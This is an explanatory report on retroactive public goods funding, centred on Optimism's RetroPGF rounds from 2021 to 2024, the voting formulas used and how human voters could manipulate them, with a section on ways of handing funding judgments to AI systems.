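# Retroactive public goods funding and its lessons for letting AI allocate money

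## Public goods, ways of funding them and the judgments each requires

Retroactive public goods funding pays for work after it has started to benefit many people, according to how valuable it turned out to be. The largest trials have taken place since 2021 around Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) with its own currency. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* (dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues) counts over $150 million paid out by these trials and related schemes that top up donations. Funders have to judge how much each piece of shared work was worth, often by comparing different kinds of work. Communities have given that job to selected voters, donors, formulas and, recently, AI models.

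### Why public goods go short of money

Economists usually define a public good as one that meets two conditions: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude people who do not pay. A streetlight is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates why such goods often go unbuilt. Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If Sally is willing to pay, Bob gains 25 by splitting the bill and 100 by leaving it all to her. If she is not, he loses 50 by paying alone and nothing by keeping his money. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. Sally has the same incentive to leave the bill to the other, which economists call free-riding, so neither pays and the station is not built, even though it would be worth 200 to them together.

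A government can break the deadlock by taxing both of them, but it still has to work out what the station is worth to each. People who expect their tax to depend on their answer have a reason to understate that value.

Free software, also called open source, has the same problem. It is code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on, usually at no charge. *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026) reports that over 96% of codebases contain some of it. One data-transfer tool, curl, has more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars and medical devices. Yet only 136 developers wrote over 80% of the lines added to 50 leading packages, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*. In an estimate quoted by Willison (2025), the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou put the supply-side value of widely used free software (roughly, what it would cost to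 write again) at $4.15 billion and its value to users at $8.8 trillion. The second figure is uncertain, and *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives the range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

Maintainers could in principle charge, but Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, collects cases of projects that tried to restrict free use and failed. Elastic tightened the licence of its search engine in 2021 to stop Amazon selling it as a service. Amazon copied the code and continued under another name, and in 2024 Elastic went back to an open licence. Still, many organisations do contribute. In a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations that Wladawsky-Berger describes, 72% contributed something, and by respondents' own estimates the benefits were 2.5 times the cost on average. These estimates concern work that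 a firm has a private reason to do, so dull upkeep that helps everybody a little can still go undone. A flaw in the logging tool log4j in 2021 and a hidden back door in the XZ compression tools in 2024 drew wide attention to this neglect.

### Paying for promises and paying for results

The usual remedy is a grant, in which an applicant describes future work and a funder pays for it in advance or in stages. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has funded work this way since 2022. Its contracts start at €50,000 and last six to 24 months, and it has put €39 million into more than 110 projects. The funder has to predict which work will matter, and checking the prediction later is hard too. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compared each of four early recipients with a weighted blend of similar projects that the fund had not supported, to estimate what would have happened without the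 money. The grants increased the number of code changes proposed and accepted, but had no significant effect on releases, contributors or closed issues (resolved bug reports and requests). Four projects are thin evidence, and whether the result is good depends on what the money was for. One of the four, curl, had a contract to clear 122 known bugs, while another had a contract to add features.

Funders can instead wait and pay for results. *Certificates of impact*, by the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2014), proposed that anyone who does some good should be able to declare a certificate for it and sell that certificate. A buyer should pay up to what they would have paid to make the good thing happen. Investors might finance a malaria vaccine, take certificates in return, and sell them to a philanthropist once the vaccine exists. The investors carry the risk of a wrong guess, and the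 philanthropist judges with hindsight. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, Christiano and Grace then set out to buy such certificates with a small budget of their own. *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) compares buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in the car maker. Christiano thought valuation remained subjective even with hindsight, since judging a certificate is just as subjective as judging the work behind it.

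Optimism, a network that handles transactions cheaply on top of Ethereum, turned payment for results into a standing programme. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, stated its principle in 2021: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." (The quotation appears in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* by OSO, a data team that has worked with Optimism since its second round.) Christiano's scheme required less agreement than this. Optimism's voters have to arrive at a single division of a common pot, whereas a certificate needs only one willing buyer, who may value it by any standard.

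Judging a project in hindsight removes the question of whether it will succeed, but dwddao and colleagues point out that funders must still judge how large the benefit was and how much of it the project caused, and that a funder who can only reward has no way to penalise work that did harm. After five rounds, OSO conceded that nobody yet had data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes than other methods. In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, Vitalik Buterin (2021) gave his impression that the first round picked somewhat better projects than a comparable donation scheme, but he noted that having a small, skilled group of voters could explain this just as well as hindsight could. The method has still spread, and Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, counts the blockchain networks Filecoin, Celo and Pocket Network among its adopters. He lists bias towards established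 projects, the quality of evaluation and the late arrival of cash as unsolved problems.

Grant-makers have good reason to consider an applicant's need, since $100,000 does more for a project with nothing than for one with $10 million. Need is less obviously relevant to rewards for past work, which are meant to influence people who are now choosing what to work on, but Buterin showed that it may still matter. He imagined a developer with a 50% chance of a reward and a 30% chance of success by some other route. If voters ignore need, the developer has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If they steer rewards to those who have not succeeded otherwise, the chance falls to 20%, which matters a good deal to someone without savings. However, voters would then have to investigate everybody's finances, and projects would have a reason to appear poor. Buterin favoured only a slight preference for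 need.

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) compares Optimism's scheme with two older ways of letting many people divide money.

In quadratic funding, people donate to projects they like and a sponsor adds to the donations from a matching pool. The formula favors projects with many donors, so a hundred people giving $1 each attract far more matching money than one person giving $100.

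In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. They vote before the projects are built, so they are judging plans, as a grant committee does.

In badgeholder voting, selected people review finished work and vote, with equal weight, on how to divide a pool of OP, Optimism's token. The rule for combining their ballots has changed from quadratic voting to the mean and then to versions of the median, according to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025).

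### Eight steps in any allocation

These schemes look very different, but running them takes much the same work. Optimism's *How Retro Funding Works* divides that work into scoping, scoring and settlement. A finer division helps in deciding which parts a machine could take over, because a machine may do one part well and the next badly.

| Step | What someone has to settle | Example from a fund for free software |
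|---|---|---|
| 1. Set purposes and budget | What the money is for and how much there is | Security work only, or teaching as well? |
| 2. Decide eligibility | Who may receive it | May a company with investors apply? |
| 3. Gather facts | What each project did and who used it | How many programs depend on this library? |
| 4. Compare projects | Which of two is worth more | The library or the beginners' course? |
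| 5. Decide how much more | The size of the gap | Twice as much, or twenty times? |
| 6. Combine judgments | How many answers become one | The mean of the ballots or the median? |
| 7. Pay | When, in what form, on what conditions | Cash now, or tokens over a year? |
| 8. Hear challenges | Who may object, and who can change the result | A maintainer disputes the count of users |

OSO gives a reason to keep steps 4 and 5 separate, though they are easy to treat as one. It concluded from the early rounds that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more valuable it is. Payments depend on how much more. Ten voters may all rank the library above the course and still disagree by a factor of ten about how much more it is worth.

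The method used to combine votes in step 6 affects how much money a project receives. Suppose three voters would give a project 2%, 2% and 11% of the pool. The median is 2% and the mean is 5%. Using the median limits the third voter's influence, which protects the fund if that voter is a friend of the project but discards the best information available if that voter is the only one who understands it. dwddao and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which medians resist conflicts of interest but flatten real differences, while rules that let strong opinions affect the result are easier to manipulate.

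### Facts, values and the meaning of "impact"

How many programs depend on a library is a factual question, so people who disagree about the number can check it. Funders increasingly rely on such counts, according to *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026). Whether teaching newcomers deserves as much money as infrastructure is a question of value. People who accept the same figures for students taught and programs kept running can still disagree about it because they care about different things.

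Retroactive funders mostly talk about "impact", a word that covers both what a project achieved and how much that is worth. The Optimism Foundation's *RetroPGF* guidance defines impact as the value a contributor has created for the Optimism community, and tells voters to look at outcomes and ignore hours worked. It lists benefits to the underlying software, to the community's governance, to developers and to end users, but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other, and it leaves each voter free to apply a different framework. Voters were also supposed to subtract a project's "profit", meaning what it had already earned, but they disagreed about whether money from investors counted. After rounds in which voters had each worked out profit in their own way, the Citizens' House voted on a definition, as its *Ratification of Round 4 Profit Definition* shows.

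Some disputes about impact are factual but hard to settle. A rise in disclosed security flaws may mean that the code got worse or that people started looking for flaws properly, and fewer code changes may mean neglect or less need for upkeep. Domenech Burin chooses measures to fit the goal of each contract, with advice from maintainers who can tell which reading is right. Expertise helps much less with the choice between teaching and infrastructure.

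Briman and colleagues measure a voting rule's error as the distance between the allocation it produces and the ideal one, which voters with perfect expertise and full knowledge would choose. If a*ₚ is project p's ideal share and aₚ its actual share, the error is the sum over all projects of |a*ₚ − aₚ|. They also list knowledge, expertise, values and concern for reputation as reasons why real voters differ. Better information would bring voters closer to agreement when they differ in knowledge, but if they differ in values, there may be no single ideal allocation to measure from, and a low error would only show that the result is close to somebody's preferred allocation.

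### How participants bend the result

When money depends on a judgment, people try to influence the judgment. In a sybil attack, one person poses as many to gain votes or matching money, or to inflate user counts. Collusion happens when voters or donors coordinate so that the mechanism pays them more than it would if each acted alone. The boundary is unclear, since neighbours who campaign for a playground also coordinate, and dwddao and colleagues list distinguishing healthy coordination from collusion among the open problems.

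Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had begun to guide policy by monetary statistics and the link between those statistics and inflation broke down, and the familiar wording dates from Strathern in 1997.

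In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when pushing the measure further is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal. If the gap is always modest, a very high score still tends to indicate real value. If it is occasionally enormous, the top of the ranking fills up with projects whose scores don't reflect their worth. Suppose a fund pays libraries by the number of packages that depend on them. An author who publishes a thousand empty packages that depend on their own library wastes the fund's money, while one who splits a sound library into fragments to raise the count makes the software worse.

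### Three ways to hand a judgment to AI

People can use an AI system at any of the eight steps, and it matters what they do with its output. When it advises, people see its answer and then decide for themselves. OSO proposed something similar with ordinary metrics, in which a formula suggests initial amounts and experts adjust them. The danger is that tired reviewers with hundreds of projects to assess will approve the suggestions without scrutiny.

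In the predictive approach, people judge a small sample of cases, an AI system estimates how they would have judged the rest, and payments are based on the estimates. OSO's proposal is partly predictive too, since it would learn over time which metrics best match the experts' opinions. Funders can test the predictions by having people judge a few more cases afresh and comparing the results. A close match shows that the system reproduces the judgments of those particular people, including their oversights.

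When an AI system decides, its own judgment settles the matter, and it has no human verdict to reproduce. This may be harmless when the system is counting how many programs depend on a software library, because anyone can repeat the count. But if it decides that a beginners' course is worth a tenth as much as a library, the people who run the course can't resolve their objection by recounting. They need to be heard by someone with the power to change the amount.

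## Optimism 2021 to 2023: badgeholders judge hundreds of projects

Optimism's community makes decisions in two chambers. In the Token House, votes count in proportion to OP holdings. In the Citizens' House, each badgeholder has one vote, so the largest holders cannot decide on their own which work deserves a reward. The rewards came from OP set aside for public goods in the original token budget, according to Optimism's *Announcing RetroPGF Round 3 Recipients* (2024).

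Between 2021 and 2023, Optimism ran three rounds of rewards called RetroPGF. Each round had far more projects to judge than the one before and used a new formula to calculate rewards from ballots.

| | Round 1 (2021) | Round 2 (early 2023) | Round 3 (late 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 million | 10 million OP | 30 million OP |
| Badgeholders | 24 selected, 22 probably active | 71 selected, 69 voted | 145 |
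| Projects on the ballot | 76 | 195 | 643 |
| Projects paid | 58 | 195 | 501 |
| Median award | $14,670 | 22,825 OP | about 45,000 OP |
| Formula | Quadratic | Mean | Median, with a minimum number of votes |

### Round 1: a small group of insiders

Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1* reports 24 badgeholders, eight from Optimism and 16 from the wider Ethereum community. Vitalik Buterin counted 22 participants in his review of the round. The most likely explanation is that two of the 24 never voted.

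The badgeholders worked from a short set of principles, OP Labs' *RetroDAO Badge holder instructions*. They were not to vote money to themselves or to people close to them, or promise anyone a vote. If another badgeholder broke these rules, they were to cast votes that cancelled out that person's votes. They could do this because every ballot was public.

Buterin saw no sign of self-dealing, but he thought it would always be hard to separate from fair judgment, because the people best able to judge a project are often friends of the team that built it. He also thought open ballots might lead a badgeholder to back a project partly to win its team's favour, or to avoid a deserved negative vote because it could end a friendship. He recommended secret ballots, and by round 3 only the Optimism Foundation and a few parties involved in running the vote could see individual votes.

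All the major winners in round 1 were technology projects, although the instructions didn't ask for that. Buterin used ethereum.cn, a site that translates technical articles into Chinese, to show what knowledge the group lacked. To tell whether such a site is excellent, mediocre or a scam, a voter needs to read Chinese, know the Chinese Ethereum community and understand what a non-technical reader finds useful. He estimated that "basically zero" badgeholders met all three conditions. Recruiting voters from more countries and specialities would help only partly, because each project might then have only one to five competent judges in a much larger group of voters.

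### Round 2: everybody gets something

Optimism recruited badgeholders for round 2 in four ways. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) lists 14 who returned from round 1, 21 picked by the Optimism Foundation, 10 elected by the Token House and 29 nominated by the other three groups. These add up to 74, but the review gives the total as 71, so some people may have qualified twice.

The 69 badgeholders who voted divided 10 million OP by percentages, so each controlled about 145,000 OP. A project received about 1,450 OP for every one per cent a badgeholder gave it, even if nobody else had looked at the project. All 195 projects received money, although the typical badgeholder had voted for 30.

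Badgeholders had little useful information. Optimism had asked each project how it supported the network and how it was funded. Many replied with their usual publicity, which focused on what they hoped to do, and listed their funders without amounts. Badgeholders therefore made up their own criteria. Some sorted contributions into large, medium and small, or checked whether a project was specific to Optimism. Several discussed whether to count future value, which the scheme was supposed to exclude.

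Optimism also tried to reward individuals within large joint efforts by proposing five "collections", each a list of contributors with a weight for every name. The one for EIP-4844, an upgrade to Ethereum, annoyed some of the people it was meant to reward. The list missed contributors even though Optimism's own developers had worked on the upgrade, and critics expected such lists to favour visible work. One developer wondered whether to choose future tasks according to what Optimism would like. Others preferred the approach of Protocol Guild, a group of core Ethereum developers that decides for itself how to share money among its members. The guild avoids such disputes by not trying to measure the quality of each person's work.

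### Round 3: 16 hours for 643 applications

Applications opened in September 2023, shortly after Optimism had given away tokens to its users. The giveaway had attracted people who sign up for anything that might pay, and 1,594 people or projects applied. In round 2, the organisers had excluded two applicants. This time, small juries of badgeholders examined 1,035 applications that others had reported for breaking the rules, and excluded 967 applicants. That would leave 627, but 643 went to the vote, probably because some of those excluded appealed successfully.

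Optimism gave its badgeholders conflicting advice about how many applications to review. It told them to focus on areas they knew well and not to feel responsible for reviewing everything, but also to aim to vote on as many applications as possible.

Cervone (2024) analysed 21,813 anonymous votes from Optimism's third round in *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* and put the average at about 200 projects per voter. (If all 145 badgeholders voted, the average would be 150.) The median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round, according to the survey in Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024). That comes to five or six minutes per project, before subtracting time for meetings and learning the rules. One badgeholder reported spending hundreds of hours, while another felt guilty from the start about not having time to do the job properly.

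Badgeholders preferred guessing roughly about many projects to judging a few carefully, and they called the result "spray and pray". Optimism concluded that the workload was unsustainable. It changed the task in round 4, and voting took less time. The applications had improved since round 2, but projects chose and reported their own figures, so voters could rarely compare them.

Optimism had expected shared lists to spread the work, with an expert on developer tools, for example, reading about those projects for everyone else. Any badgeholder, expert or not, could publish a list on any subject with a suggested amount for each project, and others could copy it into their own ballots or adjust it. Most of the 20 lists that attracted the most activity gave no clear reason for their amounts. Badgeholders could also include their own projects. Optimism recommended that they disclose this, and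 found a handful who had used lists for self-promotion.

Other aids had few users. A tool called Pairwise showed badgeholders two projects at a time and built a list from their choices. Twenty-seven people connected to it and five made lists with it. Several found it better for discovering projects than for setting amounts. In *LauNaMu's RetroPGF3 voting methodology*, LauNaMu, one of 145 voters, describes building a custom version of ChatGPT to help define what counted as low, medium or high on criteria such as accessibility and accountability.

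### Popularity and the 17-vote quorum

Badgeholders chose which applications to open, and some opened those they already knew and liked. Nothing guaranteed that a minimum number of badgeholders would read an obscure project's application, but under the rules in Optimism's *How to Vote*, a project received nothing unless at least 17 badgeholders voted on it and its award came to more than 1,500 OP. These two conditions eliminated 142 projects.

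Optimism's organiser had said in the forum thread *RetroPGF 3: Round Design* that projects should not gain an advantage by promoting themselves, and the quorum had a different purpose. Abstentions did not affect a project's median, so without a quorum two or three friends could have awarded a project a large sum while everyone else ignored it. Later in the thread, critics warned that getting votes from 17 of the 145 badgeholders would be hard for a newcomer, or for a project in an unfamiliar language. One proposed a sliding scale that capped projects with 10 to 16 votes at 30,000 OP and set lower caps for those with fewer. The organiser preferred to keep the first trial of a median simple.

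Applicants responded by messaging the voters. Every badgeholder in a small poll, which Optimism itself called unrepresentative, had received more than 15 direct messages. A contributor to the forum thread *RetroPGF Experimentation* reasoned that a project unsure of reaching 17 votes should contact every badgeholder, because any vote helps, while one sure of reaching 17 should contact only its admirers, because someone who merely likes it will vote a modest amount and lower the median.

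Some of the panic may have been needless. Voters could see how many ballots each project appeared on, and the counts stayed low until the last days. One badgeholder thought they were low because many colleagues were working in private spreadsheets and had not yet entered their votes.

In Cervone's data, projects with at least 36 votes tended to have higher medians than projects with fewer, which suggests that fame helped on the whole. Popularity bias would produce this pattern, but good projects also tend to become well known, and vote counts cannot separate the two effects. Attention could also hurt a project. Modular Crypto had 50 votes, 18 of them above 25,000 OP, but 31 small votes and a zero held its median down. Aestus Relay received only 22 votes and ended with a high median because few lukewarm voters had voted on it. Cervone was not a neutral observer, having voted in the round,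 entered a project and made many lists.

To fix both problems, a participant in the *RetroPGF Round 3 Feedback Thread* proposed dividing projects into categories of 15 to 25 and requiring anyone who votes on one project to review its whole category. Unknown projects would then get the same readers as famous ones in their category.

### Why the rewards came out flat

In round 3 a project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP, between six and seven times the median of about 45,000. Optimism thought this gap was far too narrow to reflect differences in impact. The narrow gap also led to odd comparisons between teams and individuals. Protocol Guild came first with 660,000 OP, but it had more than 100 full-time contributors, so each could expect about 6,000. The 112 people who applied as individuals received about 15,000 each on average.

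After every round, people had complained that rewards were too flat. In round 1, the leading project received exactly three times as much as the one in 25th place. The mean seems to have distributed the money less evenly than either of the other formulas. In round 2, the top tenth of projects began at six times the median reward, compared with about two and a half times in round 1. Voters and projects also changed between rounds, so this is only weak evidence of the formulas' effects.

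Voters' habits also affected the results. Nearly a third of the votes in round 3 were for between 1,500 and 25,000 OP, amounts that lifted marginal projects over the threshold and lowered the medians of strong ones. The participant in the feedback thread noticed that 9 projects had a median of 250,000 OP, 41 had 100,000 and 54 had 50,000. He took these round numbers as a sign that people cannot put a price on impact. He suggested that voters rank projects instead and that Optimism fix the prize for each rank in advance, as marathon organisers do.

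Others in the *RetroPGF Experimentation* thread objected that nobody can know a fair set of prizes beforehand, since a round might contain one outstanding project or a thousand equally good ones. One participant found it easier to judge a project alone than against all the others. The advocate of ranking replied that people judge projects inconsistently in isolation, and that a badgeholder may score projects low when hungry and high after lunch. Under ranking, whoever set the prizes, rather than the voters, would have to decide how much more one project deserves than another.

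There was no independent measure of impact, so we can't tell whether the flat result was wrong. Nor can we tell whether Optimism was right to complain that badgeholders failed to reward the builders who bring users to the network. Nearly all of the top 30 recipients served Ethereum in general, while the top fifth of projects by the fees they brought to Optimism received only 5% of the rewards, but the badgeholders may have cared more about Ethereum as a whole.

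### Three formulas

Let xᵢₚ stand for the amount that voter i gives to project p. Each formula first works out a score Sₚ for every project:

- Quadratic (round 1): Sₚ = Σᵢ √xᵢₚ
- Mean (round 2): Sₚ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢₚ, where n is the number of voters
- Median (round 3): Sₚ = the middle value of xᵢₚ among those who voted on p

Project p then receives the share Sₚ / Σ S of the pool, where Σ S is the total of all the scores.

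Suppose three voters each divide 100 points between projects A and B. Two of them give A 64 and B 36, and the third gives all 100 to B. A's share is about 42% under the quadratic formula and 43% under the mean. Under the median, A's share is 64%, and the third voter's strong preference has no effect.

The square root helps explain why the round 1 awards were so even. A voter who gives one project 90 points and another 10 adds 9.5 to the first project's score and 3.2 to the second's, so a ninefold difference becomes threefold. Quadratic funding takes the same sum of square roots and then squares it. Buterin suggested adding that step, which would have widened the gap between first and 25th place from threefold to ninefold on the same ballots.

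### Trading votes under the quadratic formula

In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues worked out how two voters can gain by cooperating under the quadratic formula. Suppose each has 100 points, and one cares only about project P and the other only about project Q. If each gives all their points to their favourite, both projects score √100 = 10. If both voters split their points equally between the projects, each project scores √50 + √50, or about 14.1, which is higher by a factor of √2. By the same reasoning, a ring of m voters with m different favourites gains by a factor of √m. Scoring by the mean offers no such gain, because each project receives 100 points in total either way. Quadratic funding has a similar weakness when donors coordinate.

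The bargain is fragile because each partner does better by cheating. If P's supporter secretly puts all 100 points on P while the other keeps to the deal, P scores 17.1 and Q only 7.1. Yu and colleagues therefore expect collusion mainly among people who vote together repeatedly and can punish cheating later, and they suggest rotating the voters. Secret ballots would also make it harder to check whether a partner kept a promise. Rotation has a drawback, though, because few people understand the projects.

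### Pulling down a median

The median has a different weakness, because opponents can reduce a project's award by giving it very small votes. Yu and colleagues modelled a version that ignores zeros, so a project's median depends only on people who gave it something. Suppose a project has votes of 10, 20 and 30, with a median of 20. If two opponents vote 1 each, the votes become 1, 1, 10, 20 and 30, and the median falls to 10. The opponents have halved the award using only 2 tokens, and after scaling, the money the project loses goes to other projects.

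Each pair of these "phantom votes" moves the median down one place in the order, so the size of the drop depends on the gap to the next vote. When votes cluster at two extremes, a single phantom vote can remove most of an award. A mean that ignores zeros can be manipulated the same way, but it falls more gradually. With n genuine votes and k tiny ones, it drops to about n/(n + k) of its former value, or from 20 to 12 in this example. A mean that counts every voter is immune because the number of voters never changes.

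Optimism's actual rule in round 3 differed from this model. It ignored abstentions but counted zeros, so an opponent didn't need to disguise an attack as a vote of 1. Badgeholders cast 788 zeros. Cervone estimated that the average zero cost a project 2,000 OP, but the effect varied widely. Immunefi had 52 votes, six of them zeros, and a median of 130,000 OP. With one fewer zero, its median would have been 165,000 OP. Solidity also lost 35,000 OP to a single zero, even though it had more than 100 other votes. Nación Bankless lost only 10,000 OP to six zeros out of 40 votes.

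None of this proves that anyone was gaming the vote. Badgeholders were supposed to give a zero to a project they thought deserved nothing, and because ballots were anonymous, we can't tell whether those who did so believed that or wanted the money to go elsewhere. Zeros also counted towards the quorum of 17 votes, so an honest objector could help a project qualify. A project with 16 favourable votes would receive nothing, but it would qualify if a seventeenth badgeholder gave it a zero. The safest tactic for an objector was to wait until the last day and give zeros only to projects that already had 17 votes.

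### Looking for a rule that rewards honest votes

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to what they want by misreporting their preference. Briman and colleagues showed that none of Optimism's first four formulas met this standard. When votes are averaged, a voter can gain by exaggerating. If one voter wants to split the money 75% and 25% between two projects and another wants 0% and 100%, the result is 37.5% and 62.5%. If the first voter instead claims to want 100% and 0%, the result becomes 50% and 50%, which is closer to what they want.

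A plain median resists this, because a voter who already wants more than the median cannot raise it by asking for even more. But the medians of different projects rarely add up to the pool, so the organisers scale them to fit, and lowering one project's median then increases the share of all the others. In one of the paper's examples, a voter wants three projects to receive 57%, 24% and 19%. If the voter submits an honest ballot, the final shares differ from these by a total of 12.9 percentage points. Claiming to want 60%, 20% and 20% reduces that total to 9.6.

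*Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* (2024), also by GovXS, proposed two solutions. Optimism could skip the scaling and let the medians determine the total paid. With round 4's ballots, that total would have been about 9.15 million OP out of 10 million. Or it could adopt "moving phantoms", a method that Rupert Freeman and three colleagues published in 2019, in which the organisers add the same set of artificial votes to every project so that the medians add up to the budget.

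For example, three voters might want to split the pool between three projects 50/30/20, 40/50/10 and 40/10/50. The projects' medians are 40, 30 and 20, which add up to only 90. The organisers add four phantom votes to each project, one more than the number of voters. All four start at 0, which makes every median 0. In the "majoritarian" version, the organisers raise the phantoms one after another from 0 to 100 and stop as soon as the medians add up to 100. In this example, they stop with two phantoms at 100, one at 30 and one still at 0. The third project then has the seven votes 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 and 100, with a median of 30. The final division is 40, 30 and 30, whereas scaling up the original medians would have given about 44, 33 and 22.

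Briman and colleagues compared the rules on seven properties, including strategyproofness, whether voting can ever leave a voter worse off than abstaining, and whether extra support can ever reduce a project's award. Optimism's round 3 rule failed all seven, partly because of its quorum. The majoritarian phantoms failed only proportionality. If two voters out of three give everything to one project and the third gives everything to another, the minority's project receives nothing, whereas the mean would give it a third. Whether a third of the voters should control a third of the money is a question of fairness, separate from strategyproofness.

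The team then simulated voters whose ballots were half a common base and half random, and measured how many tokens an attacker would have to redirect, or how many voters to add or remove, to raise one project's funding by between 1% and 30%. They repeated the attacks on a simplified set of real ballots from round 4. The phantom rules resisted these attacks best, but they often showed only small, statistically insignificant differences from the median rules in how equally they spread the money and how closely they matched the common base. The quadratic and mean formulas came closer to the base than the phantom rules did.

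Yu and colleagues instead tentatively recommended quadratic voting, based on a simulation. They ran it 10,000 times with 133 voters and 374 projects, assuming that each voter cares much more about a few projects than about the rest. They scored each attack by how far it shifted the projects' shares, with 0 meaning no change. When a few voters colluded, scores stayed below 0.02 for the quadratic formula, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for the median and 0.4 to 0.5 for the mean. When projects organised their supporters, the quadratic formula scored about 0.25 and the other two scored more than 9,000.

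The last gap is so large that much of it probably comes from the set-up. In the equations for the mean and the median, the attack replaces every vote outside the colluding group with a tiny amount. In the equation for the quadratic formula, it leaves those votes unchanged, so the attacks are not equally severe. The measure also did not penalise flat rewards, which were the main complaint about quadratic voting in round 1.

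Simulated voters also differ from real ones in that they have an opinion on every project and no friends among the applicants. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that they left out deals made before the vote and the damage a selfish ballot does to a badgeholder's reputation. That damage may restrain people more than any formula. When GovXS recalculated round 4 from the actual ballots, the largest award was 1.39 million OP with phantoms and 1.46 million with scaled medians. But those voters had filled in their ballots under another rule, and might have voted differently had they known that exaggeration would not help.

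## Optimism 2024: tests of metrics, experts and outside voters

Optimism kept using a version of the median throughout 2024, but it changed what badgeholders voted on, how many projects each had to judge and who else voted. It ran three rounds as experiments, each limited to one kind of work.

| | Round 4 (June to July) | Round 5 (September to October) | Round 6 (October to November) |
|---|---|---|---|
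| Work rewarded | Applications | Core software | Governance |
| Money | 10 million OP | 8 million OP | 2.4 million OP |
| Voters | 108 badgeholders | 84 badgeholders, 27 guests | 78 badgeholders, 60 guests |
| Each voter judged | Up to 16 metrics | 20 to 30 projects | 20 to 30 projects |
| Projects | 230 paid | 79 paid | 88 eligible |
| Question | Do metrics work better than reading applications? | Do experts vote differently? | Do randomly chosen outsiders vote differently? |

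### Round 4: voting on metrics

Round 4 rewarded teams whose programs ran on the Superchain, a family of networks built with Optimism's software. Badgeholders chose from 16 metrics, such as the number of new users a project had brought in or the transaction charges ("gas fees") it had generated, and gave each chosen metric a weight. In outline, voter i's weights implied a share of the funding for each project p, xᵢₚ = Σₘ wᵢₘ sₘₚ, where wᵢₘ is the weight the voter gave to metric m and sₘₚ is the project's share of the total for that metric. For example, if a project generated 10% of the fees and brought in 2% of the new users, a badgeholder who gave each of those metrics half the weight would in effect have given the project 6%.

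Optimism then combined these shares using scaled medians, as in round 3. It capped awards at 500,000 OP, shared out the excess and dropped projects below 1,000 OP. In the analysis by Briman and colleagues, this rule passed one of the seven tests that round 3's rule had failed, because extra support could no longer reduce a project's award.

The badgeholders liked the new method. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that they spent an average of two hours voting, compared with 16 in round 3, and that 71% of those surveyed thought metrics measured impact more accurately than reviews of individual projects. They were less enthusiastic about the results, which they rated 4.8 out of 7. As in round 3, nobody could check these opinions against an independent measure. Some of the work now happened before the vote, when badgeholders attended a workshop and answered surveys about the metrics, and OSO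 led the effort to build them. Projects were also easier to compare than in round 3 because they all ran on networks that record transactions publicly.

Rewards were no longer spread evenly. The top 20% of applicants received about 70% of the money, and the median project received 13,000 OP. A popular application can have a thousand times as many transactions as an obscure one, so badgeholders who gave weight to transaction counts made the rewards more unequal. The wider spread therefore does not show that badgeholders had become better at telling large contributions from small ones.

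How much of the gap between projects carried over into funding depended on what voters cared about. Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* sorts the ballots into three groups. About a quarter of voters concentrated on gas fees, which got 47% of their weight on average. If everyone had voted like them, a project at the threshold of the top tenth would have received 16 times as much as the median project. About a fifth preferred measures that narrow the gaps between projects, and their ballots alone would have produced a ratio of six to one, compared with the actual nine to one. All the voters had the same figures, so better data would not have settled the disagreement.

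Metric-based voting could also reward only what someone had managed to count. In a survey before the vote, 39% of respondents wanted to reward the quality of a project's contribution to the network, and 16% preferred growth. On the actual ballots, growth metrics received 41% of the weight and quality metrics received 9%. Only 38 badgeholders had answered the survey, and some may have changed their minds in the month or more before voting. Cervone suggests that weak quality metrics were another reason. Several that badgeholders had discussed, including how efficiently a program used gas, never reached the ballot.

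### What the metrics left to judgment

Four of the metrics came in two versions, one linear and one logarithmic. On a linear scale, a project with 10,000 transactions scores ten times as much as one with 1,000. On a plain logarithmic scale, the two score 4 and 3, so the larger project scores only a third more. Late discussions among badgeholders showed that many had not understood this, although logarithmic metrics appeared on 60 of the 108 ballots. Optimism's own example is also confusing because it gives the smaller project half as much as the larger one, which is correct only if the scale starts at 100 transactions instead of one. The choice of starting point can shift a lot of money between projects.

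The voting page showed how each project performed on each metric, and some badgeholders complained that this let people pick their favourite projects first and then choose weights to favour them. This tactic was limited because 16 weights cannot produce every possible division among 230 projects, and no weights can help a project that scores badly on every metric. Hiding the projects would have made the metrics harder to judge, since Optimism found that badgeholders could tell whether a metric was good only after seeing which projects did well on it.

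Even the counting involved contested judgments. Ten of the 16 metrics relied on a model of "trusted users", which was meant to identify addresses that belonged to real people. Some badgeholders thought it excluded too many real users, while others thought it let in bots. Some newer applications create a fresh address for each user, and the model could not distinguish these from fake accounts. Optimism expected any such model to involve a trade-off between excluding real users and letting in bots.

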